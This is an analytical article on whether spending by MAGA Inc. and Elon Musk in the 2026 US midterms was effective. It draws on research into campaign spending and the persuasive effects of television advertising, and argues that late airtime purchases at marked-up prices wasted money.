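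MAGA Inc. deliberately spent on seats that Republicans might lose. In a good year for the party, many of those candidates would have won and the same plan would have looked clever. Its one clear success was in Tennessee, where it spent $1.7 million, but a Republican was likely to win that district anyway, so the result is weak evidence that the money made the difference.

### Elon Musk's money

Elon Musk put more into the midterms than MAGA Inc. did, although he said in May 2025 that he would do "a lot less" political spending. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reported that he had given more than $276 million between July and early October alone.

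Estimates of Elon Musk's total spending differ. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) puts it at $445.6 million through October 14. He then gave another $40.9 million, bringing the total to the $486 million that Bloomberg reported, as quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). CNBC counted $515 million, which may include money for groups that do not report to the FEC. Mesa's figure partly leaves out that money. Musk's net spending was lower than these totals because his super PAC, America PAC, refunded him $20 million after the election.

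Musk's success rate depends on whether it is measured by candidates or by dollars. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) reports a BBC finding that 44 of the 106 candidates he backed lost. The other 58% won, a respectable record in such a bad year for Republicans. He did much worse by dollars because he put more than $200 million, over two-fifths of his money, into the Texas Senate race. PaidForPolitics' 1% success rate for MAGA Inc. is also measured by dollars.

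Musk said in November that he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much for so little, then added, "or maybe it would have been much worse without that". The effect of the money can't be observed directly because it depends on what would have happened without it.

### Whether the money kept races close

MAGA Inc. has made a similar argument. Inquisitr, citing The Independent, reported that a spokesperson said the committee's spending had kept races competitive. But the spokesperson said this when the committee disclosed its end-of-August balance, before about 95% of the year's spending appeared in its reports, so the claim cannot cover the whole campaign. Keeping races competitive is also a low standard, since a candidate can still lose a competitive race.

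Gary Jacobson (1978), in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, found that House incumbents who spent more did worse. This was because incumbents spent heavily when they were in trouble, not because their advertisements drove voters away. For the same reason, MAGA Inc.'s poor record is weak evidence of how well its advertisements worked.

Steven Levitt (1994) separated the effect of spending from candidates' personal appeal in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*. He compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their appeal stayed much the same between elections while their spending changed, and he found that the extra money had very little effect.

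Television advertising can move votes, though usually not many. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti, compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of presidential advertisements. A fairly large advantage in advertising, one standard deviation, changed the gap between the candidates by about half a percentage point. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, found larger effects in races below the presidency, where voters know less about the candidates and so are more likely to learn something new from an advertisement.

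These findings suggest that MAGA Inc. could have saved a few Republicans in very close races, but saving the majorities would have taken far more. Republicans would have had to reverse six Senate results to keep that chamber with Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote, and 43 House results to keep the House. No study of ordinary campaign advertising suggests effects that large, especially when the other side is also advertising heavily.

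Texas was a particularly poor place to look for voters whom more advertising could sway. Paxton and Talarico were the subject of hundreds of millions of dollars in advertising, and by October few Texans probably needed more information about either. The same $37.6 million might have had more effect in House districts where voters had barely heard of the candidates. PaidForPolitics lists dozens of House races in which MAGA Inc. directly spent less than $100,000, although its affiliates may have spent more there.

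### The price of waiting

Some research supports advertising late. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which Governor Rick Perry's campaign in Texas let researchers randomize when its advertisements started in different television markets. The advertisements raised Perry's support substantially, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) reports a compatible result from 49 field experiments, mostly on methods such as canvassing and mail. Contact close to a general election had an average effect of about zero on voters' choices. Contact months earlier sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before election day.

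Trump's groups waited until September to buy airtime and sometimes paid more than five times what the same airtime would have cost earlier, Beaumont reported. Campaigns often reserve autumn airtime months ahead, while it is still cheap. MAGA Inc. had reason to broadcast late, because many voters would have forgotten June advertisements by November, but it could have bought the airtime early.

Nobody has published a figure for how much the groups overpaid in total, and five times the early price was the extreme. If they paid even twice the early price on average, half of their television budget bought no extra airtime. MAGA Inc. had held more than $300 million since New Year's Day and could easily have afforded to book sooner. These avoidable markups are the best evidence that some of the money was wasted, and they would have been even if Republicans had won.
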